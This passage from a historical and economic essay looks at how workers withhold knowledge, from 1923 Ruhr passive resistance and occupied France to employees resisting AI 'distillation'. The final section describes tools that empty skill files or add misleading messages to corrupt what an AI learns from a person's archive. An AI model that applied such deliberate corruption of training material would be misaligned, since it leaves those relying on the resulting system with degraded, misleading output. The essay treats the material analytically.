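Bernstein's experiment reduced how much managers could see but did not test the effect of closer watching. The evidence that watching led workers to hide their methods comes from what the students saw and heard. Research on electronic monitoring partly supports his doubts about monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a finding that employees who resented electronic surveillance were more inclined to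 act against their employer's interests.

Workers still choose whom to hide things from. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes people who conceal their use of AI from managers but discuss it openly with colleagues. One of them said, "We completely hide it from management and our product people". The study suggests that colleagues can often recognise AI-assisted work, while managers cannot. Workers at Precision also freely showed newcomers the methods they hid from supervisors.

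None of these workplaces had complete surveillance. The workers at Precision could hide their methods because managers were not always there. With a camera above every bench, anyone watching the recording could have learned the quicker method from the woman applying stickers. She could have hidden it only by following the instructions, and the line would have fallen behind. Her manager might have noticed the drop in output and realised that something was missing, but he would not have known what she was doing differently.

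Skills that people cannot put into words can still be observed, as the example of an engineer recording a failing pump suggested, but only if people use them in view of others. A manager with unlimited cameras could stop workers from secretly using better methods, but he could not make them reveal a method they were willing to stop using unless he could tell they were holding back and punish them for it.

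It would have been cheaper for Precision's managers to stop reprimanding workers for departing from the instructions and judge them by their output, which is roughly what happened behind the curtains. This worked there because the workers wanted to meet their targets and took pride in beating other lines. Workers who wanted their employer to fail could have used the same privacy to slow down.

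## Foot-dragging under occupation: the Ruhr in 1923 and German-ruled Europe

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield, to collect coal that Germany owed. Unlike the phone workers in southern China, the people of the Ruhr wanted the occupiers to fail. For more than eight months, officials, miners and railwaymen refused to help them, and the Allies received little more than a third of the coal they had been getting. But the resistance ended in hunger and the collapse of the German currency. Between 1940 and 1944 Germany took far more from occupied France than the Allies had taken from the Ruhr, and it is much harder to tell how much French workers held back.

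### The occupation of the Ruhr

After the First World War, Germany had to pay reparations, partly in goods such as coal and timber. When it fell behind, about 60,000 French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr on 11 January 1923, and their number later rose to 100,000. MICUM, a mission of 72 experts, mostly engineers, came with them to supervise the mines and factories. The French expected German workers to stay at their posts and take orders from the new management.

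The German chancellor, Wilhelm Cuno, called for passive resistance, which meant refusing to obey the occupiers or help them remove coal. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College, his government prescribed no particular methods but asked people to rely on "their own intelligence, their knowledge of the details and facts". Gene Sharp, who argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of those they rule, later drew on the campaign.

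Berlin also funded the resistance, covering between 60 and 100 percent of wages in the Ruhr and giving firms loans and compensation so that they would keep their idle workers. With a government paying them, the Ruhr's workers could hold out much longer than the women who boycotted transplanting in Sedaka.

The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, believed that German industrialists and their friends in government had staged the resistance. In his article on why the campaign failed, *Arbeitgeber, Arbeitnehmer und das Scheitern des passiven Widerstands 1923 im Ruhrgebiet*, the historian Conan Fischer argues that the resistance came mainly from the workers and their unions. In the first days of the occupation, most of the mining companies even offered to keep delivering coal to MICUM if it paid them, but the German coal commissioner forbade it.

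### What officials and miners kept back

The syndicate that sold coal for the Ruhr's mining companies moved its headquarters, archives and operating plans to Hamburg, outside the occupied area. MICUM's engineers could inspect a mine and see what it produced, but they no longer had the records of how the whole coalfield worked. Other Germans hid files or gave the occupiers false information, and the German government ordered postal, telephone and telegraph staff not to cooperate.

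The Germans were withholding ordinary written information, not tacit knowledge. A clerk could have explained the syndicate's plans to a French engineer in an afternoon, and the engineers could have reconstructed much of them by visiting the mines. Withholding the information therefore protected the Germans only until someone collected it again.

Two days after soldiers arrested five leading mine owners on 20 January for refusing to deliver coal, about 75,000 miners and steelworkers went on strike. At many mines, managers and workers cooperated through works councils, elected committees that a 1920 law had created. In March, for example, managers and workers at the Schlägel und Eisen mines drew up joint guidelines on what to do when the occupiers interfered. Fischer thinks consistent daily resistance in the mines would hardly have been possible without the councils.

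The French tried to turn the workers against the owners. In February, officers told the works committee of the Shamrock mine that the industrialists had cheated everyone by postponing 50 billion marks in coal tax. The workers replied that this could not be true, because their own representatives sat on the public bodies involved and would not have allowed it. A miner named Luckfeld added that France had expelled trade unionists from the Saar, another German coalfield under its control. The miners had many quarrels with their employers, but did not believe the French army would treat them better.

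### Running a railway without its staff

Steelworks in Lorraine relied on trains to deliver their coal, so the railways mattered as much as the mines. The strike soon spread to the Rhineland, the region to the west that Allied troops had occupied since the war. In Bad Kreuznach, every train stopped at half past two on 31 January. A railwayman's diary quoted in *Die Ruhrkrise 1923 und ihre Auswirkungen*, a German regional history text, records that officials and workers all went home.

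General Jean Degoutte, who commanded the occupation, put French railwaymen into the stations he most needed for rail links to France and Belgium. According to the Evening Post's *Left Bank of Rhine* (1923), he hoped the junior German staff would work with them, so he would not have to bring in more Frenchmen. In Bad Kreuznach the French put up posters telling the staff to return, but none did.

At the end of January a British correspondent in Cologne counted 3,500 French railwaymen and thought the number ridiculously small. *French Staff Too Small* (1923), his dispatch in the Evening Post, put the normal requirement at 70,000 skilled men for 700 stations. The French had about five men per station, but they did not have to run the normal timetable. When trains started again in Bad Kreuznach after two weeks, they carried only soldiers, military supplies and French railwaymen. American officials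 similarly ran a reduced schedule of flights in 1981.

The newcomers already knew how to drive a train or work a signal, but they did not know this network, and some of the Germans made it harder to learn by taking down the signs in stations and signal boxes before they left. A signalman who finds a row of unmarked levers has to work out which one moves which set of points before he can safely let a train through. He can try them one at a time while someone watches the track, but this is slow in a busy junction, and a mistake may derail a train.

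Many trains derailed that winter, including military ones. Some may have derailed because their crews did not know the line. Others were probably sabotaged, since German railwaymen removed rails and blocked lines with empty wagons and timber. The reports don't separate the two causes, so we can't tell from them how much damage came from lack of knowledge alone.

The occupiers also had trouble telling which Germans were willing to help. On 1 February, the newspaper dispatch *In the Ruhr* reported that many railwaymen had offered to return to work unconditionally, but the authorities hesitated to take them because of recent sabotage. Within days, another dispatch, *France & Reparations*, described men who had pretended to be willing, driven their trains into open country and disappeared. The French began sending their own experts along on trains with German crews. The false offers made genuine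 ones less useful, because the French had to use skilled men to watch other skilled men.

Two weeks later, Franco-Belgian commissioners took control of all railways in the Rhineland and the Ruhr. The New Zealand Herald's *Protection of Trains* (1923) reported that they would also put German hostages beside the French and Belgian engine drivers on every train. The hostages might deter people from sabotaging the track, but their presence did not help drivers who did not know the line.

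On 20 March the occupiers announced a permanent railway administration, the Régie. They recruited local replacements, whom the Bad Kreuznach diarist called riffraff, and expelled almost all the town's striking railwaymen. Many civilians refused to travel on Régie trains and called anyone who did a traitor. The boycott reduced the Régie's fare income but did little to stop coal shipments.

### Trains that escaped and lines that blew up

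Railwaymen also kept locomotives and wagons out of French hands by driving them into unoccupied Germany. On Easter night, they got eight fully loaded goods trains away towards the town of Wesel. The historian Gerd Krüger shows in *Ein Fanal des Widerstandes im Ruhrgebiet* that 305 heavily armed members of nationalist paramilitary groups guarded the route, and that only luck prevented a battle with the occupying troops. Social Democratic railwaymen who had taken part reported the paramilitaries to the Prussian authorities.

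Krüger also found that sabotage began alongside passive resistance. On 10 January, the day before the invasion, an engineer at Krupp, the steel and arms firm, sent for Heinz Hauenstein, a former paramilitary leader. The firm asked him to build an organisation to watch French troops and blow up the main railway lines to the west if the French tried to remove coal. A senior railway official had already assembled twenty experienced men from Württemberg for similar work. Krüger suspects that such plans were older than the invasion, because nobody could have put them together in a day or two.

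The secret sabotage makes the Ruhr a less clear test of withholding than the name "passive resistance" suggests. During the campaign, a coal train might fail to reach France because its German driver refused to work, its French driver took the wrong track, or someone blew up a bridge.

### How much coal reached the Allies

Britain stayed out of the occupation but followed its results. Hansard (1924), the official record of the British Parliament, gives average monthly deliveries of reparation coal, counting coke as the amount of coal needed to make it.

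| Period | Tons a month | Compared with 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 1,500,000 | About the same |
| 1922 | 1,505,000 | – |
| January to September 1923, during passive resistance | 547,700 | 36 percent |
| October 1923 to January 1924, after it ended | 996,400 | 66 percent |

The figures for 1923 and 1924 are estimates, and leave out some coal that Luxembourg bought directly. They also include coal that Germany continued to send willingly to Italy, which averaged 129,600 tons a month until September. The other Allies therefore received only about 418,000 tons a month. Measured against 1922, the total shortfall during the nine months was

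(1,505,000 − 547,700) × 9 ≈ 8.6 million tons.

The loss was heaviest at the start. According to Time, German officials claimed that the occupiers got only 238,000 tons of coal and coke out of the Ruhr in the first three months, instead of the 4.2 million that Germany would otherwise have delivered. If that is right, the British figures imply an average of nearly 590,000 tons a month over the next six months, about seven times the earlier rate. This is only a rough estimate, because the British and the Germans may have counted coke differently, and German officials had reason to make the French look helpless. But it suggests that the occupiers learned to move a good deal of coal while the resistance continued.

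They did so partly by taking fuel that was already above ground, which required no miners. French troops had seized 18 coke yards that spring, and Time reported that the French hoped to collect about 200,000 tons of coke a month, half of what they had received before. They still had to load the coke and run the trains, and the Régie took months to do that properly. By July the French minister for public works was telling his cabinet that the railway service was constantly improving, though he was not a neutral source.

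Coal deliveries are also an imperfect measure of the occupation's success, because Poincaré wanted more than reparations. *Ruhr Occupation* (2016), Conan Fischer's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, quotes him predicting that "by March or April Germany will fall to pieces". A government with that aim could accept months of poor deliveries if the resistance was ruining Germany faster than it was hurting France.

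### Hunger, expulsion and worthless money

The occupiers closed the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany and expelled people who would not cooperate, often with their families. On 5 October the *Amtsblatt der Reichsbahndirektion, Karlsruhe* (1923), the gazette of the Karlsruhe railway administration, printed a proclamation in which the German president said that the occupiers had driven more than 180,000 men, women and children from their homes. By August 1924 violence and accidents involving the occupying forces had killed 137 people, including thirteen workers whom French soldiers shot at the Krupp works just before Easter.

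The blockade did not officially apply to food, but it badly disrupted supplies, and around 300,000 starving children left for farms in unoccupied Germany. The workers were in a much worse position than their government, which could not easily get bread to the railwaymen it ordered not to work.

The government also could not keep paying the wages. The Ruhr produced little tax revenue while it stood idle, so the government printed money to cover them. A dollar cost about 17,000 marks at the start of the year and 4.2 trillion at the peak of the inflation. The occupiers made matters worse by stopping shipments of banknotes. In August mine managers could no longer find enough notes to pay their men, and younger miners, some under communist leadership, turned on the managers. The works councils now spent their time calming the workforce and negotiating small advances on wages.

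Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, complained that month that there was hardly any passive resistance left. He said businesses had come to terms with the French and even the police had given in. Gustav Stresemann, who had replaced Cuno as chancellor, called off the campaign on 26 September.

The occupiers defeated the railwaymen and miners by making refusal too hard to sustain, and did not need to learn what the men knew. Every month of the campaign hurt Germany more than the last, as prices rose and food grew scarcer, while the French slowly got better at running the trains. Delay therefore helped the occupier in the Ruhr, whereas in Sedaka it had helped the threshers.

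France did not gain much from its victory. Deliveries rose after September but stayed a third below their 1922 level until at least January. As the French currency weakened, Poincaré needed help from Britain and the United States, which both disliked the occupation. The American-led Dawes Plan of 1924 reduced Germany's payments and required France to leave, and the last troops left in August 1925. The resistance probably helped Germany get these terms by making the occupation costly and unpopular, but foreign bankers and governments granted them almost a year after the Germans had gone back to work.

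### How Germany made France pay

Germany defeated France in June 1940 and left much of the work of governing it to a French administration in the town of Vichy, under Marshal Philippe Pétain. It could therefore extract a great deal without running French factories itself. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, explain how this worked:

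1. Germany charged France for the cost of its own occupation. The bill was 400 million francs a day, far more than the German troops in France cost.
2. The Banque de France, the central bank, paid by creating money in a German account.
3. German agencies used the account to buy trucks, food and other goods from French suppliers. An artificial exchange rate overvalued the German mark by at least 50 percent, which made French goods cheap.
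4. Vichy tried to keep prices down by taxing people, selling them government bonds and rationing what they could buy.

A French truck maker who accepted a German order ran the plant with his own knowledge, so the Germans did not need to know which lathe was unreliable or which foreman could fix it. He also had customers, wages and profits to think about. In the Ruhr, MICUM had dealt with mine owners whose government forbade them to sell, whereas Vichy allowed sales to the Germans and supplied the francs to pay for them.

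| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5 percent |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 percent |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 percent |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 percent |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9 percent |

The occupation covered only part of 1940 and 1944, so the shares for those years understate the burden. Adjusted for inflation, the payments came to 479 billion francs, more than France's GDP in 1939. The percentages only approximate the share of output that Germany took, because at first the Germans could not spend the money as fast as it came in, and official GDP left out a large black market. The table also excludes what German forces seized, most of it in 1940.

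Scherner and White give a more direct estimate in the introduction to their book *Paying for Hitler's War*. They report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and that half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort by 1943. Occupied and allied countries together covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. Denmark, which also had a modern economy, delivered only about a tenth of its output. Scherner and White attribute such differences to politics, so a small contribution does not necessarily mean that workers were resisting.

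The two occupiers took different approaches to staffing the railways. In 1923 the French expelled German railwaymen. In 1940 the Germans agreed to release captured French soldiers who had worked on the railways in the occupied zone, according to a paper published by AHICF, a French railway history association. The men went back to lines they knew. Over the next four years, 45 million tonnes of ore and fuel passed through the border crossings of the French railways' eastern region.

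Farmers hid much more than railwaymen did. By one estimate that Scherner and White quote, 20 to 25 percent of Dutch agricultural production never appeared in the official figures. Like the Malaysian rice farmers who avoided the tithe, Dutch farmers knew what they had grown, and inspectors could not check every barn. The hidden food probably did more to feed Dutch families than to weaken the occupation. Scherner and White conclude that such diversions did not greatly hinder the Germans.

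### Slow work, hungry workers and missing steel

French output fell during the occupation, and some workers said afterwards that they had worked slowly on purpose. To test this, a historian would have to separate foot-dragging from the other causes of lower factory output.

Suppose a factory built 500 trucks a month before the war and builds 250 under occupation. If it now gets steel for only 350, the shortage explains 150 of the missing trucks. Some of the other 100 may be missing because the workers are hungry, bombs have damaged the building, the power fails every afternoon, or the best mechanics are in German prison camps and their replacements are still learning. Deliberate slowness can account for whatever is left, but it leaves no record of its own. Even the steel shortage may be partly deliberate, since a manager who wants to build fewer trucks can order too little or let a delivery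 go missing.

Hunger is also hard to measure. A historian who relied on official rations would overestimate it, because people also ate food that farmers had hidden. He might then blame hunger for a deliberate fall in output. Absence from work is similarly hard to interpret, because a man who stayed away for a day to buy potatoes in the countryside may have been hungry, glad of the excuse, or both.

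The political scientist Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), blamed the decline of western Europe's occupied economies on shortages of raw materials, not on active or passive resistance. Dutch industry gives his view some support. After a long slump, its output boomed in the first years of the occupation because of German orders, which would be surprising if most Dutch workers had been holding back. But the boom does not rule out foot-dragging, because a factory that had stood half empty in the 1930s could double its output even if everyone in it worked well below capacity.

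### Ford's trucks

Ford's French subsidiary made trucks for the German army at Poissy, near Paris. It is a useful test case because the company said after the war that it had deliberately made fewer than it could have. The historians Talbot Imlay and Martin Horn examined its conduct in *The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II* (2014).

Such a policy would have been easy to hide. Ford's managers knew better than any German inspector how many trucks they could build from a given supply of parts, just as Taylor's machinists had known how fast they could cut steel. They could also blame shortages, since there were always real ones.

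But the company had a strong reason to say this after the war, when French courts were punishing collaborators. British aircraft also bombed Poissy in the spring of 1942, forcing Ford to scatter its production over several sites. This would have reduced output even if everyone had worked as hard as possible, so the low number of trucks is weak evidence of foot-dragging. It would be stronger evidence if the same workshops, with the same supplies, had worked faster for French customers than for the German army.

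Proof that managers held back would not establish their motive. A manager who expected Germany to lose might have saved steel and limited wear on his machines so that the firm could sell cars after the war. He might also have feared that a busier factory would attract more bombers. The German army would have received fewer trucks whatever the motive, but a manager acting for these reasons would keep production slow only while it suited the company.

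### René Carmille and the census of Jews

René Carmille could have obstructed the Vichy government in a way few others could have detected. He was an army administrator and one of France's leading experts on punched cards, which stored facts about a person as holes so that machines could sort and count the cards. Under Vichy he ran the national statistical service. A 1941 census of working-age people included a question about whether they were Jewish, and his service also took on work for a separate census of Jews.

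Edwin Black, in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), presented Carmille as a saboteur who delayed the work and made sure his machines never punched the answer to the question about Jews. Carmille did belong to the Resistance. The Germans arrested him in Lyon in February 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp in January 1945.

French historians have been more cautious about the story. Carmille built his service for Vichy, and secretly also hoped to use its files to mobilise a new French army. The office was new and short of machines and trained staff, so its work would have been late in any case. His resistance record makes deliberate obstruction believable, but it does not show what he did with these particular cards. Sabotage of the census would be hard to confirm now, because he would have tried to make the delay look like an ordinary technical problem.

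Whatever Carmille intended, the Paris police did not need his machines to find Jews. Paris was in the zone that German troops occupied from the start, and its police had their own card index of Jews, which clerks had compiled by hand from a registration in October 1940. The police used it to find victims for the mass arrests of July 1942. Carmille's actions may have protected people elsewhere, mainly in the south, but most French Jews lived in Paris.

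### The Simple Sabotage Field Manual

In January 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, issued the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* for agents who would encourage civilians in enemy territory to make small, deniable trouble at work. Some of its suggestions involved physical damage, but many only required people to feign incompetence convincingly. Workers were to be slow and blame their tools, while managers were to insist on the proper channels and refer decisions to large committees. The manual also advised skilled workers never to pass on their experience to newcomers.

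The advice has become popular as a joke about office life because much of it describes things people do with no wish to help an enemy. The sabotage was meant to look like ordinary behaviour, which makes its results almost impossible to count. Nobody seems to have measured what the manual achieved. That would require comparing workplaces where agents had spread its advice with similar ones where they had not. By 1944, bombing, shortages and the approach of Allied armies were disrupting work all over occupied Europe, regardless of the manual.

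### Does conquest pay?

Liberman used the Ruhr and German-ruled Europe to examine whether an invader can profit from conquering an industrial country. One long-standing view is that it can't, because modern people identify with their nation and a complicated economy depends on their willing cooperation. The conqueror would end up with idle factories and a hostile population. On this view, practical knowledge gives occupied people more power as their economy becomes more advanced.

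Liberman argued that the opposite is often true if the occupier is ruthless. People in an industrial society live on wages and bought food, and anyone who controls money, transport and the police can threaten both. They also have more to lose, which gives their employers and officials a reason to collaborate. He estimated that a conquered industrial country was worth about half as much to the conqueror's war economy as a committed ally. As evidence, he noted that western Europe contributed far more per person to Germany's war effort than Poland, the Soviet Union or the Balkans did.

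The French payments strongly support his argument. They were enormous and lasted four years, and Germany got them at low cost because French officials and firms did most of the work. The last months of the Ruhr campaign also fit his argument, since the region's workers depended on wages and on food from elsewhere, and their resistance collapsed when both ran out.

The first months in the Ruhr favour the opposite view. France had tens of thousands of soldiers there and extracted only a small fraction of the coal it had previously received for nothing. Liberman explained such failures by arguing that an occupier might be unwilling to use enough force for moral, economic or diplomatic reasons. France did face pressure from Britain and the United States. But it also expelled tens of thousands of families and let a region go hungry, and it is not obvious that more brutality would have helped its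 railwaymen learn to work the signal boxes any faster. Liberman's explanation also risks becoming circular if an occupier is called ruthless only when it succeeds.

The comparison also leaves out the role of each country's own government. In 1923 the German government, operating from outside the occupied area, paid the Ruhr's workers to refuse, whereas in 1940 the French government paid Germany's occupation costs and expected its citizens to cooperate. A railwayman in Paris might have been as patriotic and skilled as one in Essen, but he faced far worse consequences for refusing. Germany's success in France may therefore owe as much to the Vichy government as to German ruthlessness.

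In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Liberman's work, the historian Alex Danchev objected that Liberman had defined profit too narrowly. Germany's conquests brought it coal, trucks and francs, but they also provoked a coalition that destroyed it. That is a good reason for a government not to invade its neighbours, but little evidence that resistance at work is effective, because the coalition won with its own armies and factories. Liberman thought that if the Allies had not come, and the German army had stayed loyal and brutal, occupied Europe "might still be working for the Nazis today."

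## Employees asked to teach AI systems

Taylor needed a quarter-century of experiments to replace what machinists knew about cutting steel. An employer today can build an AI system that does office workers' jobs, starting with the emails, chats and documents they produce every day. Chen calls this employee distillation in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*. Most of these workers don't want their employers to fail, but they worry that nobody will need them once the AI system has their knowledge.

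### An AI copy of a colleague

On 30 March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released a free program called colleague.skill. He built it in under four hours, according to the South China Morning Post, for when a colleague quits and leaves behind "a mountain of unmaintained docs".

A skill, in this sense, is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) can load when it needs them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, explain how the program writes one about a person:

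1. The user names the person and supplies chat logs, work documents, emails or screenshots. The program can import messages from workplace apps such as Feishu, DingTalk and Slack.
2. A language model extracts how the person works, including procedures, standards and rules of thumb. It separately extracts how the person communicates.
3. The program writes the results into text files that anyone can read and edit, and combines them into a skill.
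4. Users correct the skill in ordinary language, for example by typing "he would not say that". The program keeps the earlier version in case the correction makes things worse.

An agent with an engineer's skill might check new code for security problems before smaller matters, because the engineer used to do so. The underlying AI model stays the same and follows the skill's instructions.

In its first five days on the code-sharing site GitHub, the project collected more than 6,600 stars, a kind of public bookmark, The World of Chinese's *Social Chinese* (2026) reported. People began to joke about "refining" their colleagues. Zhou was uncomfortable with this and said he had wanted to preserve knowledge, not replace workers, according to Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market*.

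Stars measure interest rather than usefulness. Zhou and his co-authors left it to later studies to determine whether a skill faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work. Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes one copy of a former employee in use at a gaming media company in Shandong province. He had agreed to be copied, and the copy answered routine questions, prepared slides and sent calendar invitations. Someone at the company admitted that it was not as smart as the man himself.

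### Correct but useless text

Some companies ask employees to write skill files about their own jobs for AI systems. Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, these workers could use a counter-tool called anti-distill. It separates the general statements anyone could make from what the worker learned on the job, and replaces the latter with vague text. It then saves the edited file for the company and a private backup of everything it removed.

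The directory entry ara.so's *Anti-Distill Skill Sanitizer* (2026) includes an example about deployment, which means putting new software into service.

| What the engineer wrote | What the company receives |
|---|---|
| Before deploying, ask Wang Fang in operations. She controls the calendar of Friday release freezes, which nobody has written down. | "Deployments follow the team's release process and coordination guidelines." |
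| The test system leaks memory. Restart one part of it before any load test, or the results will be wrong. | "The staging environment should be validated before load testing." |
| The script that moves users to the new version fails above about 500 connections. Limit traffic to 200 requests a second. | "traffic is managed carefully during cutover" |

Nothing in the right-hand column is false, so the engineer can defend it if a manager complains. The waterworks operator had the same defence for the thick manual she handed over, which did not mention the faulty gauge. But an agent that followed the emptied file would run the load test without restarting anything and report the wrong results.

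None of these facts is tacit, and the engineer has probably typed them into a chat whenever a new colleague asked.

The tool has three strength settings. In *Anti-distill Skill*, the announcement of the tool, its maker kokimemo advises workers to leave about 80 percent of the core knowledge in the file if the company reviews submissions thoroughly, 60 percent for everyday purposes, and 40 percent if the company checks only that they have handed something in. Workers who follow this advice hide the least from the employers who check most carefully, much as the threshers in Sedaka beat their sheaves more thoroughly when the farmer was nearby.

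*When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, by Luo, Tang and Han, describes a second tool, keep-a-hand.skill, made by an AI researcher given the pseudonym Lu Cheng in the paper. The tool helps a worker identify the abilities that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, and withhold them while handing over standard procedures. That may be easier to get past a manager, because the company receives something it can use.

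### Who made anti-distill, and does it work?

Reports differ on who made anti-distill. Luo and her co-authors credit Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background. Other reports name Koki Xu, who also has a legal background and whose first name matches the name of the newsletter that announced the tool. Deng and Xu are probably one person using two names, since both accounts describe a program that produces an emptied file and a private backup.

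The two camps were less hostile than the names of their tools suggest. Deng said she was not against AI, only its malicious use. Zhou's paper acknowledges the GitHub account that hosts anti-distill, among many other contributors. The public gallery for colleague.skill also includes *本科生科研组反蒸馏.skill*, a template for students who are leaving a research lab and do not want their supervisor to distill them.

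Nobody appears to have published a test of whether anti-distill works. The tool drew more than four million views within four days, but that shows only curiosity. The figures of 80, 60 and 40 percent are the maker's descriptions of the settings, not measurements. A proper test would give the original file to one agent and the emptied file to another, set both the same jobs, and compare the results. It would also check whether managers notice that a file has been emptied. An employer could ask an AI to reject any file that contains no names, numbers or exceptions, and the deployment example would probably be rejected.

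Researchers have started to test similar defences. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark called AntiSkill-Bench, which covers cleaning conversations before distillation and altering the finished skill.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPersona*, identify a more basic weakness of Anti-distill, which changes only the file the worker hands over. If the company has kept her emails and chats, it can build a skill from those instead, and she cannot edit them.

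They therefore designed a defence for someone who can only add new messages. Their program uses her old messages to estimate her position on 16 scales of personality and communication, such as politeness, orderliness and preciseness. It then writes new messages showing the opposite traits and adds them to the archive to mislead any program that distills it. Wang and colleagues report strong and consistent results with several datasets and models.

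But this defence disguises a worker's personality, and her employer may care more about her knowledge. An AI copy that gets an engineer's manners wrong could still contain her knowledge that the test system has to be restarted. An orderly worker would also have to send messages that made her look disorganised to keep up the disguise.

### Meta records keystrokes and screens

In April 2026 Meta began collecting its employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents to train AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company wanted to "learn how smart people work". Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) says the programme was called the Model Capability Initiative and that employees could not opt out.

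Employees reacted angrily. Luo and her co-authors report that some called Meta an "employee data extraction factory". Meta was laying off large numbers of people at the time, so those who remained had reason to suspect they were training their replacements, though the timing does not prove that Meta intended to replace them.

Workers can withhold less when their employer records them than when it asks them for a document. A Meta engineer could leave a method out of a document, but to hide it from a recording she would have to stop using it at her desk, as the phone workers at Precision did when a supervisor came near, and her work would suffer.

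The recording also captures habits she would never think to write down. If she restarts part of the test system before every load test, an AI trained on recordings of her screen could learn to do the same without any record of why she does it. But it would miss what she says to Wang Fang in the corridor and the options she considers and rejects without touching the keyboard.

### Experiments on sharing knowledge with AI

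We can't infer from angry comments how many people would actually refuse. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports an online experiment with 1,039 employed Americans in early 2025. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen half, the video also explained that companies can train such systems on recordings of employees doing their jobs.

People who saw that explanation were less willing to document their work in detail, to accept more monitoring, or to share work-related messages from their private accounts. Unwillingness rose by 35 percent on an index combining five such questions. More of them also said they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

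These answers show only what people said they would do, so the economists also tested what people would do in practice, in an experiment with 971 people described in a later draft of the study, from March 2026. All the participants earned money by answering surveys, which AI can also learn to do. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41 percent of those who had seen the explanation turned down a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data, compared with 25 percent of the others.

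With nearly 500 people in each group, a 16-percentage-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2025 draft reported a much smaller effect, about 3 percent, on whether people would let an AI learn from the survey they had just taken. The drafts describe different questions and different numbers of people, so it is hard to say why the effect grew.

Even in the later experiment, 59 percent of those who knew what the data were for took the $10. They were selling survey answers to researchers, not the knowledge behind their main job to an employer who could dismiss them. More people might refuse if their careers were at stake, though fewer might refuse if their boss were the one asking.

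*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to real work. The study gave 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing each a realistic problem from their own field. A human resources specialist, for example, had to deal with an employee who complained about a manager but did not want the complaint filed. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then discussed it with two simulated coworkers. A language model turned their answers and discussions into a draft skill, which they could correct.

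Song and colleagues then asked whether the organisation could store the material for others to use. They had randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the question.

| Who would use the knowledge | Participants | Agreed to share | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| AI systems | 30 | 23 | 7 |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 2.6 percent of the time. That is below the usual threshold of 5 percent, but if one more person in the AI group had agreed, the figure would have been about 5.3 percent. Participants gave similar answers when the researchers asked to put their skills in a real repository, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

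Those in the AI group expected to lose more control over how others used their knowledge and more of the influence their expertise gave them. Still, more than three-quarters agreed to share. The language model had already written the draft skill from their answers before they were asked, so an employer with the same material would not need to ask.

### Why hiding knowledge can pay

Cullen and her co-authors also built a mathematical model of the choice workers face. Suppose an insurance clerk's work is worth $100 a day to her employer, and bargaining gives her half of whatever she adds, so she earns $50. By next year, an AI trained on full records of her work could do $60 worth of work a day in her place. The employer would still have that $60 if she left, so she would then add only $40 and earn $20.

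In general, if her work is worth θ, the AI can produce α without her, and she gets a share γ of what she adds, then

next year's wage = γ × (θ − α),

or nothing if the AI is at least as good as she is.

Now suppose she hides half of what she knows this year, so the AI learns to produce only $30 of work a day. Next year she will add $70 a day and earn $35 instead of $20. She comes out ahead if the trouble and risk of hiding cost her less than that extra $15 a day. A contract requiring full disclosure would not stop her, because her employer does not know what she has left out.

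When a worker hides what she knows, her employer gets less output this year and a worse AI next year. The worker may lose too, because an employer that expects her to hold back will offer her less this year. In an extreme case, where workers face no penalty for hiding their knowledge and reveal none of it, Cullen and her co-authors prove that both sides end up worse off than if the AI did not exist. No real office will match that case, because a clerk who used none of her knowledge would soon lose her job. But it explains why an employer might do better by promising not to train an AI on its workers, if they could believe the promise.

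Workers also gain less from hiding what they know when their colleagues share it. If the AI needs only one good clerk to copy, and one has already shown it everything, it will still reach $60 even if another hides what she knows. Withholding therefore tends to spread or collapse across the whole group, as a strike does.

### Selling data alone or together

In the 2025 experiment, Cullen and her co-authors described three possible laws to participants who had seen the explanation about training data. The most popular would let individual workers own and sell their data. The draft reports support for this law as about 70 percent in the text but 64 percent in a chart. The chart shows about 46 percent support for each of the other two, collective ownership and a ban on using work data to train AI.

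In their model, the most popular law could leave workers worse off than they would be without AI. Suppose three equally good clerks, Ana, Ben and Carla, each own their data and can take it with them if they leave. The AI needs data from only one of them to reach $60 a day.

| Who has sold | Ana's wage next year | Ben's | Carla's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Ana | $50 | $20 | $20 |
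| Ana and Ben | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| All three | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Ana loses nothing by selling her data first. If she left, the employer would lose both her and the only data it had, so she can still bargain for $50. But her data let the employer do without Ben or Carla, so their wages fall to $20. Ben then has nothing to lose by selling his data too. Once he does, the employer no longer depends on Ana's data, and her wage also falls.

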